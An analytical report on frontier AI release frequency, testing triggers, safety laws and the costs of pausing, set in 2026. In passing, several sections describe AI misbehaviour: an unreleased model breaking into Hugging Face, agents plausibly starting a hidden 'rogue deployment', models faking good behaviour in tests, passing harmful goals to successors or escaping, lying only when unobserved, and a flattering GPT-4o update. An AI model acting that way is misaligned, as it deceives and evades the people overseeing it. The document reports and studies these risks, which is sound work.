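Zhang and colleagues did not study testing delays, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what an overlapping delay costs. In their game, each of the two developers has about 40% of the market when their models are equally old. If one developer's public model gets older while its rival's does not, the developer loses yearly profit at a rate of

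a = margin × θ × s(1 − s) × g = 0.6 × 2.74 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.06 ≈ 0.42

Here *a* is a fraction of the whole market's annual revenue per year of extra age. It is the slope of the demand curve at one point, so it works only for short delays.

Suppose testing delays each of the developer's releases by four weeks but doesn't delay its rival's. The developer's public model is then always four weeks older than it could be, and its market share falls from about 40% to 35%. It loses 0.42 × 4/52, or about 3.2%, of the market's revenue each year. Its profit before release costs was about 24% of market revenue, so the delay reduces that profit by roughly 13%. The developer would pay about the same amount in release fees at the lower costs in the game.

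| Cost | Share of annual market revenue, per year | In a $50 billion market |
|---|---|---|
| Six releases at 0.4% each | 2.4% | $1.2 billion |
| Four releases at 0.6% each | 2.4% | $1.2 billion |
| Four releases at 0.8% each | 3.2% | $1.6 billion |
| A four-week overlapping delay that the rival does not share | 3.2% | $1.6 billion |

Fees give a developer a reason to take larger steps, because halving the number of releases also halves the fees. A four-week overlapping delay gives it a strong reason to test faster but not to take larger steps, because every model reaches the market four weeks late whether the developer releases four a year or twelve. The exception is a developer whose staff can test only one model at a time, since four weeks of testing per model would limit it to thirteen releases a year, about Anthropic's rate in 2026.

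Each week of overlapping delay costs about $400 million a year in a $50 billion market, so a developer could spend tens of millions on extra testers and computers to cut a week and still save much more than it spent. Slow switching by buyers doesn't protect the developer, because the delay recurs with every release. A delay that rivals share costs much less, because all their models become outdated at the same rate. A safety rule therefore costs each developer much less if it binds all of them than if only one adopts it.

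OpenAI had both types of delay in the summer of 2026. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. These were blocking delays, and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

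The other cause of the slowdown was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. After further tests, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and released the model two days later, so the finding could have delayed the release by at most 27 days. If OpenAI kept working on Astra's successor during that time, it lost sales but no progress. It would be worse if every release brought a delay that stopped work on the next model, because the developer would fall further behind each time. It could then lose less ground by releasing less often.

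### What triggers a full assessment at each developer

By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies for managing severe risks, and nine covered when or how often to test, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A policy can require a full assessment with each release, after a set time, after a set increase in computing power, or when a model reaches a set level of ability. The three largest American developers now use different combinations of these triggers, and none requires a full assessment for every release.

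| Developer | What triggers the full process | What a smaller update gets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Elapsed time (a Risk Report every three to six months), or a significantly more capable model | A system card, which is a report on one model |
| Google DeepMind | The first outside release of a new frontier model, or a later version with important new abilities | A check of its general ability, sometimes with short danger tests |
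| OpenAI | A new or updated model that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards don't cover | Lighter tests where OpenAI sees a need |

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models, along with any models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Staff can analyse similar models as a group. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of one launch every 29 days, a single report would cover three to six launches. The company publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks.

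Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment for the first release of a new frontier model outside the company, although Google can exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it both has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Staff check for such changes by testing post-trained versions of the model, mostly with general benchmarks.

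OpenAI relies mainly on capability thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the High threshold in an area such as hacking. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Astra was the first model to reach Critical, and OpenAI has said it will revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

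Earlier policies tied testing more closely to computing power. In 2023 OpenAI planned to repeat its tests each time a model's "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more hardware, doubled. Anthropic set its trigger at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold one in its first framework, in 2024. These triggers did not depend on how a developer divided its progress into releases. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 required a comprehensive assessment of any model notably more capable than the last one assessed that way.

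Anthropic at first tested every three months as well. After finishing one round of tests three days late in 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It was still writing some reports for single models in February 2026, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 five days after releasing the model. Two weeks later it adopted the present system of periodic reports. Anthropic's main reason for the new policy was that one company cannot keep the risk from AI low alone, but an extra release now also adds less paperwork than it would under a rule that required a full report each time.

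### What the law requires for new and modified models

Company policies became a model for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out. The laws also treat updates similarly to the policies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers decide which modifications are substantial and must explain how they do so in their published frameworks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, regardless of how often they release models.

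New York's legislators rewrote the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so it will probably raise the same question about what counts as a substantial modification. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Incident reporting and the yearly audit apply regardless of how many models a developer releases.

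Obligations under European law depend more on whether a release counts as a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, further training by the same developer generally counts as part of the original model's lifecycle, which begins with its main pretraining run. A point release on an old base model is therefore likely to need an updated report, while a release on a new base needs a new one. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

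The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the law, sets out when to update these reports. OpenAI says it updates a report under the code if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip this update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the code's definition, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

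The last exemption suits a developer that releases often. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would be within a month of its next launch about two-thirds of the time. The successor needs its own assessment, so the exemption mostly saves OpenAI from documenting a model it is about to replace. But if the successor counts as a version of the same model, and OpenAI judges the change immaterial, neither may get a full new report.

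### Whether these duties favour larger steps

A testing or compliance requirement that applies to every release makes each one more expensive, which favours larger, less frequent releases. The size of this effect depends on the release's other costs. With a longer interval between releases, a developer pays the release cost less often but has an older model on sale. If the profit it loses grows in proportion to the model's age, the interval with the lowest total cost grows with the square root of the release cost. If a release costs $200 million and testing adds $17 million, the best interval becomes about 4% longer, which adds two to three days to a 60-day interval. If a small update costs only $20 million without testing, the same $17 million makes the interval about 36% longer. Requiring full testing for every release would therefore discourage small updates the most, even though they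 have the least need for it.

Current rules mostly spare developers from repeating the full testing and compliance process for every release by requiring less for small updates. They can even encourage small steps, because a developer that splits one large improvement into two releases may avoid the full process both times. But when a release crosses a danger threshold, the developer has to build new safeguards whether the model is just over the threshold or far beyond it, so it has a reason to put more improvement into that release. Those safeguards can then serve many later models, so further small releases again need little compliance work.

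Developers also increasingly do safety work during training and internal use, before they decide on a release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal OpenAI has not yet reached. A developer does such work whether or not it releases the finished model, so the work gives it little reason to release less often.

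Automation reduces the work of repeating tests. Software or a language model scored every answer in McFadyen and colleagues' seven sets of tests, so running them on another model requires computing power but little human marking. People still have to decide what the results mean, which has become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

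Outside evaluators can save time if they have standing access, because they don't have to start afresh with each model. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and the following month OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. Such evaluators can study a model during training and already know the company's systems when it is ready for release. They can also follow changes between versions, including versions that are never released. However, both companies can redact what is published, and they may increase the number of evaluators more slowly than the number of releases.

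The release record suggests that testing and compliance duties have pushed developers only weakly, if at all, towards larger and less frequent releases. OpenAI and Anthropic each released models four to five times as often in 2026 as in 2023, while their testing grew and the first laws took effect. They might have released even more often without these duties, but the duties clearly did not outweigh the commercial reasons for speed. A fast schedule may instead lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 because of this risk.

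### How small changes can escape a full assessment

Under lighter rules for small updates, many small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a full assessment. For example, a developer might require a full assessment only when a model gains 4 points over the previous one on Epoch AI's index. The six updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added 11 points in all, but the average gain was about 1.8 points, which is below that threshold and within the index's margin of error.

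Williams and colleagues describe a similar danger when developers judge a model's risk by comparing it with rivals' models. A company may accept a small increase in risk because a competitor's model is almost as dangerous, and other companies may then do the same. Each increase looks acceptable, but together they can erode safety standards unnoticed, which the researchers call a "boiling frog" effect. At least six developers had provisions for such comparisons in October 2025. Frequent releases would give them more occasions to use these provisions, each time with a new rival model for comparison.

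A developer can prevent part of this drift by choosing a fixed point of comparison. Google compares a new version with the last fully assessed one, so the gains from several updates count together. It also sets its warning levels low enough to trigger before a model becomes dangerously capable, and it can test more often if progress speeds up. The weak point is the second condition for a new assessment, which is met only if staff judge that the improvement could undermine the earlier case for safety.

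Anthropic's extra analyses are more open to drift because each new model is compared with every model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public, even in a system card. If each small release comes with such an analysis, the next one may never look significantly more capable. The regular Risk Reports limit this drift, but ability can still grow considerably between two reports. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models gain 14 index points a year, which is 3.5 points in three months and 7 in six. Even 3.5 points is more than GPT-5 gained over o3.

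General benchmark scores can also miss the changes that matter most for safety. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that had the same public name. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. An evaluator who had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the model's hacking ability, and a short check with general benchmarks might not have revealed the difference.

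## What stopping at intermediate models costs in lead time

A developer can usually test one model while it trains the next. A more cautious developer might delay the next training run until its staff have studied the last model. It would then build several intermediate models on the way to the strongest one it can make, pausing after each. Rivals would catch up during these pauses, shortening the developer's *lead time*, which is how long rivals would need to reach its present capability.

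### An illustration with four stops

Suppose a developer is 12 weeks ahead of its closest rival and has a year of progress to make. It splits the work into k equal steps and waits three weeks after each one before starting the next training run, which adds 3k weeks in total. With four steps, the developer takes 64 weeks instead of 52 and finishes at the same time as the rival, which never stops. With twelve steps, it finishes 24 weeks after the rival.

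At the frontier's recent pace, each of the four steps would add about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index. The last of the four stops comes after the final model. A developer that went straight to that model would probably study it too, so the intermediate models account for 9 of the 12 weeks.

If a share v of the work on the next model can continue during a stop, the stops add 3k(1 − v) weeks instead of 3k. An intermediate model may also speed up the remaining work, because staff can use it to write code and run experiments. If each model makes later work 10% faster, the four 13-week stages take 13, 11.8, 10.7 and 9.8 weeks.

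| What happens at each of the four stops | Total time | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| All work on the next model waits three weeks | 64 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Two thirds of the work continues | 56 weeks | 4 weeks |
| All work waits, but each model makes later work 10% faster | 57 weeks | 5 weeks |
| All work waits, but each model makes later work 20% faster | 52 weeks | Less than a week |

No developer has published how much a single model speeds up its research. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that a typical Anthropic engineer shipped about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Research may not have sped up as much, because experiments also need computing power and time. The faster rivals improve, the sooner a stop would use up a developer's lead. A lead of 0.24 units on Zhang and colleagues' capability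 scale lasts 12 weeks at the recent pace of 1.03 units a year, but 6 weeks if rivals improve twice as fast.

A developer can also sell its intermediate models. If buyers switch immediately, the demand equation in Zhang and colleagues implies that a developer that starts level with its rivals at 27% of the market would average about 10% over a year without a release. It would average about 17% if it released each intermediate model after three weeks of study. In a market worth $50 billion a year, the difference is about $3.4 billion in revenue, or $2.1 billion in profit at a 60% margin. Three releases would fit into the year, and together they would cost $600 million at the lowest release cost in the release game.

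However, a developer can use or sell an intermediate model without stopping its next training run. The extra revenue and faster research are therefore reasons to build intermediate models, but not to stop at them. The main benefit of stopping is what the staff learn, including whether the model is safe to use for research. Anthropic's models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Nolan reports that the company warned investors that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models.

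### What rivals gain from a public release

A developer that keeps an intermediate model private reveals little to rivals unless someone leaks or steals the model. Once the model is on sale, rivals know that its abilities are achievable, and they can copy its features or train their own models on its answers.

Knowing that an approach works saves rivals from dead ends. DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1 in about four months, even though OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much of that speed came from OpenAI's example. Product features can spread even faster. In December 2024, Google gave Gemini a feature called Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. OpenAI launched a product with the same name less than two months later, and the search company Perplexity followed within another two weeks.

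Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples and trained a small Meta model on them, for less than $600 in total. In a blind comparison, they preferred each model's answers about equally often. But later that year, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley found that such copies mostly picked up ChatGPT's style, and closed little of the gap in ability with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

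Distillation works better when the developer copying a model can see that model's reasoning. DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model, and the trained model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when it was trained with reinforcement learning and without those examples. However, DeepSeek was copying its own model, and rivals usually can't see a closed model's full reasoning.

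In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These figures show the scale of the alleged effort, but not how much the companies' models improved as a result.

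Followers have come closer to the frontier. Zhang and colleagues found that the best model with downloadable weights was 0.76 units behind the best model overall in early 2024 and 0.39 behind in May 2026. At the frontier's recent pace, those gaps equal about nine months and four and a half months. Distillation may have helped close the gap, but so may better research and more computing power.

Copying also reduces how much of its lead a developer loses by stopping. A rival that relied entirely on the leader's models could not overtake it, so the leader could stop without losing first place. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. But rivals that do their own research would keep advancing if the leader stopped.

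Public release also gives the developer feedback from users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its edit-suggestion model on whether users accepted the suggestions. In September 2025 the company reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Such feedback can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, and the model flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. Neither case shows whether feedback lengthens a developer's lead, since rivals also collect feedback.

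### How fast leads close

Zhang and colleagues also measured how long a developer's advantage lasts after a strong release. They tracked 22 developers from March 2024 to October 2026 and compared each one's best public model with the average for the five leading developers. Forty-seven releases improved a developer's relative position by at least 0.15 units. The estimated gain was 0.51 units in the month of release, of which 0.33 remained after six months and 0.20 after a year.

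The researchers conclude from this and two similar calculations that a capability lead decays at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, so it halves in 12 to 17 months. A single version's revenue share decays at 3.2 log points a year, five to six times as fast. The lead lasts longer because a developer keeps its data, methods, infrastructure and pretrained models when it replaces a version. The estimate is imprecise. The main calculation gave a rate of 0.74, with a 90% interval from 0.17 to 1.42. Counting only jumps of at least 0.25 units gave 0.47, with an interval that includes no decay.

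These leads belonged to developers that kept working. A developer that stops falls behind at the full rate of its rivals' progress, so it loses about 0.24 units over four three-week stops. That is more than the 0.20 units left a year after a typical jump, so the developer would end up in a slightly worse position than before the jump.

For a developer that wants to stay in front, the closest rival matters more than the average of five. The lead on Epoch AI's index typically lasts only about seven weeks. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) predicts that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. A single three-week stop would then use up most of that lead.

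### What developers say about slowing down alone

Anthropic has said repeatedly that it would achieve little by stopping alone. When it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). In June the company argued that the world should keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the company also said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part.

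In July, employees of several developers made a similar case in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Kaplan, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

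Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

Yet OpenAI unilaterally paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer after the Hugging Face breach. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman calls the breach the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and says that developers may have to pace AI development so that society has time to adapt. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the short pause did not stop it from competing. But OpenAI was responding to an emergency, and the pause doesn't show that it would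 accept a planned stop after every model.

Governments forced other delays in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 nevertheless led Artificial Analysis's index at the start of September. The government measures restricted access to finished models, so they are weak evidence about what a developer would lose by halting training.

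### The September 2026 calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do, and a more capable group might cause catastrophic damage. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and letting outsiders confirm the results, while training continues.

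The essay sets out three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

Other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the same day. The Israeli news site ynet presented the launches as evidence that developers were still competing despite the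 calls to slow down. But much of the improvement was in price and speed. Opus 5.5 roughly matched Fable 5.1, which Anthropic already sold, and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Developers could release models like these while slowing the frontier.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October S-1 as again committing the company only to the embedded evaluators. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence, and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

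Anthropic's legal structure gives it more freedom to slow down than most companies have. It is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. An independent trust can generally choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic describes competition as the obstacle to slowing down, and its dependence on rapid revenue growth adds to the pressure.

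### Whether to spend a lead on safety

Stopping is more useful when a developer can learn more from the model it has. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and likens alignment research on them to studying human psychology through bacteria. Current models are far more informative. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The 12 weeks in the illustration are a small part of that year or two.

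A developer also has to decide when to use its lead. In the illustration, reaching the final model in four steps leaves only three weeks to study it before the rival catches up, while going straight to it would leave all 12. CA23 believes Anthropic has chosen the second course, racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using its whole lead for alignment research.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* says that safety work becomes more valuable as models approach a dangerous capability, which is a reason to save lead time for that point. But developers may not recognise that point when they reach it, and earlier stops give them a chance to find problems before then. The essay also warns that waiting near a dangerous capability without doing useful work can make things worse, because thieves have longer to steal the model's weights and more developers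 may reach the same capability.

Kaplan's objection was that rivals will keep working during any stop. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a reply to a post by the blogger Scott Alexander against pausing alone, Irving (2026) argues that a developer can limit how much lead it loses. It would publicly stop its frontier training runs, move staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if others did not follow. A four-week trial would reduce its lead by about four weeks, or less if some preparation for the next run continued. Companies could instead each promise to pause if the others do, but Irving doubts that such promises are easier to obtain, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals would do.

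### The case for joint limits

If rivals stop too, a developer can take time for safety without losing its place. The demand equation gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. In the earlier example, three equal developers each have 27% of the market. The table shows one developer's share after different groups stop for 12 weeks, assuming buyers respond immediately and everyone who doesn't stop improves at the usual pace.

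| Who stops for 12 weeks | The developer's share afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 27% |
| This developer alone | 16% |
| The other two large developers | 36% |
| All three large developers | 23% |
| The whole market | 27% |

The developer sells more if it keeps improving its models, whatever the other two do. If all three agree to stop, each avoids most of the sales it would lose by stopping alone, but they still lose customers to companies outside the agreement. They would gain from the agreement only if they valued the extra safety, or any savings on research, more than those lost sales. The losses would be larger if outsiders were closer to the frontier. Zhang and colleagues estimate that recent progress in models with downloadable weights roughly doubles the rate at which closed developers would lose market share if they all stopped improving their models.

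An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers, which make the best models with downloadable weights. The AI Futures Project still favours starting with domestic limits and then trying to extend them abroad. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though fairly pessimistic about both.

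Companies that agree among themselves to slow down could also break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Each company would need to know that the others were complying, which is why the plan starts with embedded evaluators.

In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had left some ideas out of its draft AI bill partly because they were so new. Anthropic was still working out whether and how the pacing proposals could become law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). By early December, Amodei had published a second essay with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them a speed limit meant to prevent AI systems from fully taking over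 the work of improving themselves.

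## Whether frequent releases keep capability steps small

A speed limit on AI progress would need new laws or an agreement among rivals. There is less need for one if competition already makes progress gradual. The hopeful argument has three premises:

1. Frequent releases keep the steps between public models small.
2. If public steps are small, developers are also taking small steps in training and in their own use of AI.
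3. Small steps leave enough time to learn from each model before the next one arrives.

The release record only partly supports the first premise. The average step from one best model to the next grew from 1.3 to 2.2 points on Epoch AI's index, but frequent releases kept it from growing further. If a new best model still arrived only every 80 days, progress of 14 points a year would make the average step about 3 points.

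### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of gradual progress *iterative deployment*. It releases a model, watches how people use it, and applies what it learns to the next one. The approach grew out of GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. OpenAI feared people would misuse the model, so the company released four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that worry misplaced but says it led the company to iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Ten years* calls the strategy one of the company's best decisions and says it is now the industry standard.

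OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for releasing weaker systems before AGI, meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so OpenAI doubts that anyone can plan for AGI in advance. If people use weaker systems first, they can find problems and write rules while mistakes still do fairly little harm. The company wants to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

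This reasoning depends on AI developing gradually, because today's models would teach people little about AGI if it came as a sudden leap. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected such a leap, but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, each helping to make the next one safe. It describes lessons from earlier models, however, as "useful but not definitive". Altman adds that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that developers may sometimes have to work with governments to solve serious problems before going further.

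Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a related argument about society as a whole. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, he and Cotra discuss whether the world would get enough warning of dangerous AI. Narayanan thinks many safety measures make the world more fragile because they try to stop a danger from ever appearing. If they fail, people face it at full strength with no experience of a milder form. If weak models spread first, people can build an "immune system" of defences that improves as the models do.

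Ajeya Cotra, who studies how to prepare for advanced AI, replied that the change might happen inside AI companies. They could use their best models mainly to speed up AI research, and put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested. The public would then suddenly encounter very capable AI. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he expects AI systems to learn much of what they need from real work in real organisations. But he agreed that he would change his mind about a lot if companies were rapidly handing broad decisions to AI internally. Both wanted companies to disclose how they use their own models.

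Some of the evidence they wanted has since appeared. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude could independently lead 26% of the company's AI research and development work. In Cotra's example, AI systems also handled purchasing and large sums of money.

### What developers learn from visible faults

Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Brundage argued that *How we think about safety and alignment* favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible proof of immediate danger. The staged release of GPT-2, which OpenAI presents as an example of its old, overcautious approach, looks much like iterative deployment with more caution at the start.

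Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the assumption of continuous progress is far too strong and that AI development has already gone through several sudden changes.

Even if progress is continuous, a developer may wrongly conclude that it has fixed a fault. Suppose users catch a model lying about its work, and the developer trains it until the complaints stop. The training may have removed whatever made the model lie, or it may have taught the model to lie only when nobody is likely to notice. Complaints would fall in either case. To tell which happened, the developer needs tests that it has not trained the model to pass, and these take time to build. Commercial pressure favours the quicker fix, and customers may tolerate some misbehaviour from a model that saves them a lot of work.

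Using a model can still reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of an unreleased model exposed failures that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, improved its tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. OpenAI takes this as support for iterative deployment. But its staff found the failures before the public had the model, so a developer can learn this way without frequent public releases.

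The danger can also start before a release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Small steps between public models don't prevent this if the internal models are far ahead.

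### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In spring 2026, Anthropic's internal models moved well ahead of its public ones. The company released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release. Willison explains that Mythos could find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them.

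Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a similar tool. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

The public releases showed little of this progress at first. Nine days after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored only 1 point above Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index. Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. Within two weeks, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks security work. It scored 4.8 points above Opus 4.8, or about four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. This was one of Anthropic's largest steps, and it came after one of its shortest intervals between releases because the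 company had been holding back a stronger model.

The US government then placed Fable 5 under export controls three days after its release, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at first. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during talks with officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries, before releasing the model widely in July. He did not say what the changes were (Fortune, 2026).

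Competition did not keep the capability steps between public releases small in this case, and those releases poorly reflected what Anthropic had built. But Anthropic disclosed Mythos and let some outsiders use it. A developer that kept such a model secret would give the public even less warning.

### The argument against delaying only public release

The author of *Beware delaying public deployment* thinks Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. The essay is mainly about two dangers: AI systems with harmful goals taking control, and a small group using AI to seize power. Its argument starts from how a developer builds a successor:

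1. Staff use a new model internally, where it carries out AI research.
2. That model helps to build a more capable one, and influences what goals the successor has.
3. The developer tests the successor and decides whether to release it.

If the internal model has harmful goals, it may pass them on to its successor before anyone runs the release tests. A sufficiently capable successor may also fake good behaviour during those tests or escape from the company. By then it may be too late to stop it, so the essay argues that developers should intervene before they use a model for research.

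Delaying only the public release also widens the gap between what a company has and what everyone else understands. Outside researchers can't study the newest model, and officials and voters may not realise how quickly AI is improving. The author thinks giving access to a few partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of a full release. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. If a model can almost automate AI research, the author would prefer the company to release it publicly before using it for that research.

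The essay acknowledges several objections to public release. Release helps criminals as well as researchers, and a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Release also helps rivals, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback, because it speeds up AI development and shrinks the leader's lead. A delay to public release could also be a first step towards slowing development. The essay still favours release, but with low confidence, and describes current Mythos-level models as posing little risk of catastrophe. The recommendation would be much harder to defend for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

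### Why defenders may need a head start

Landolt and colleagues reach a different conclusion about hacking. Their *Oracle's Gambit* model treats a release as a game with three players: a developer, a defender who repairs software and an attacker who exploits it. The developer can release the new model to both sides at once, keep it from both, or give it to the defender first. It chooses a head start of W weeks to maximise

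developer's payoff = defender's welfare − cost of delay × W

The defender must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a released patch. Each side tries one step a week, and the AI model it uses determines its chance of success.

Nobody can observe these chances directly. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who estimated them from published test results.

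| Model | Find a flaw | Build an exploit | Write a patch | Test a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 12% | 22% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 14% | 24% | 29% |
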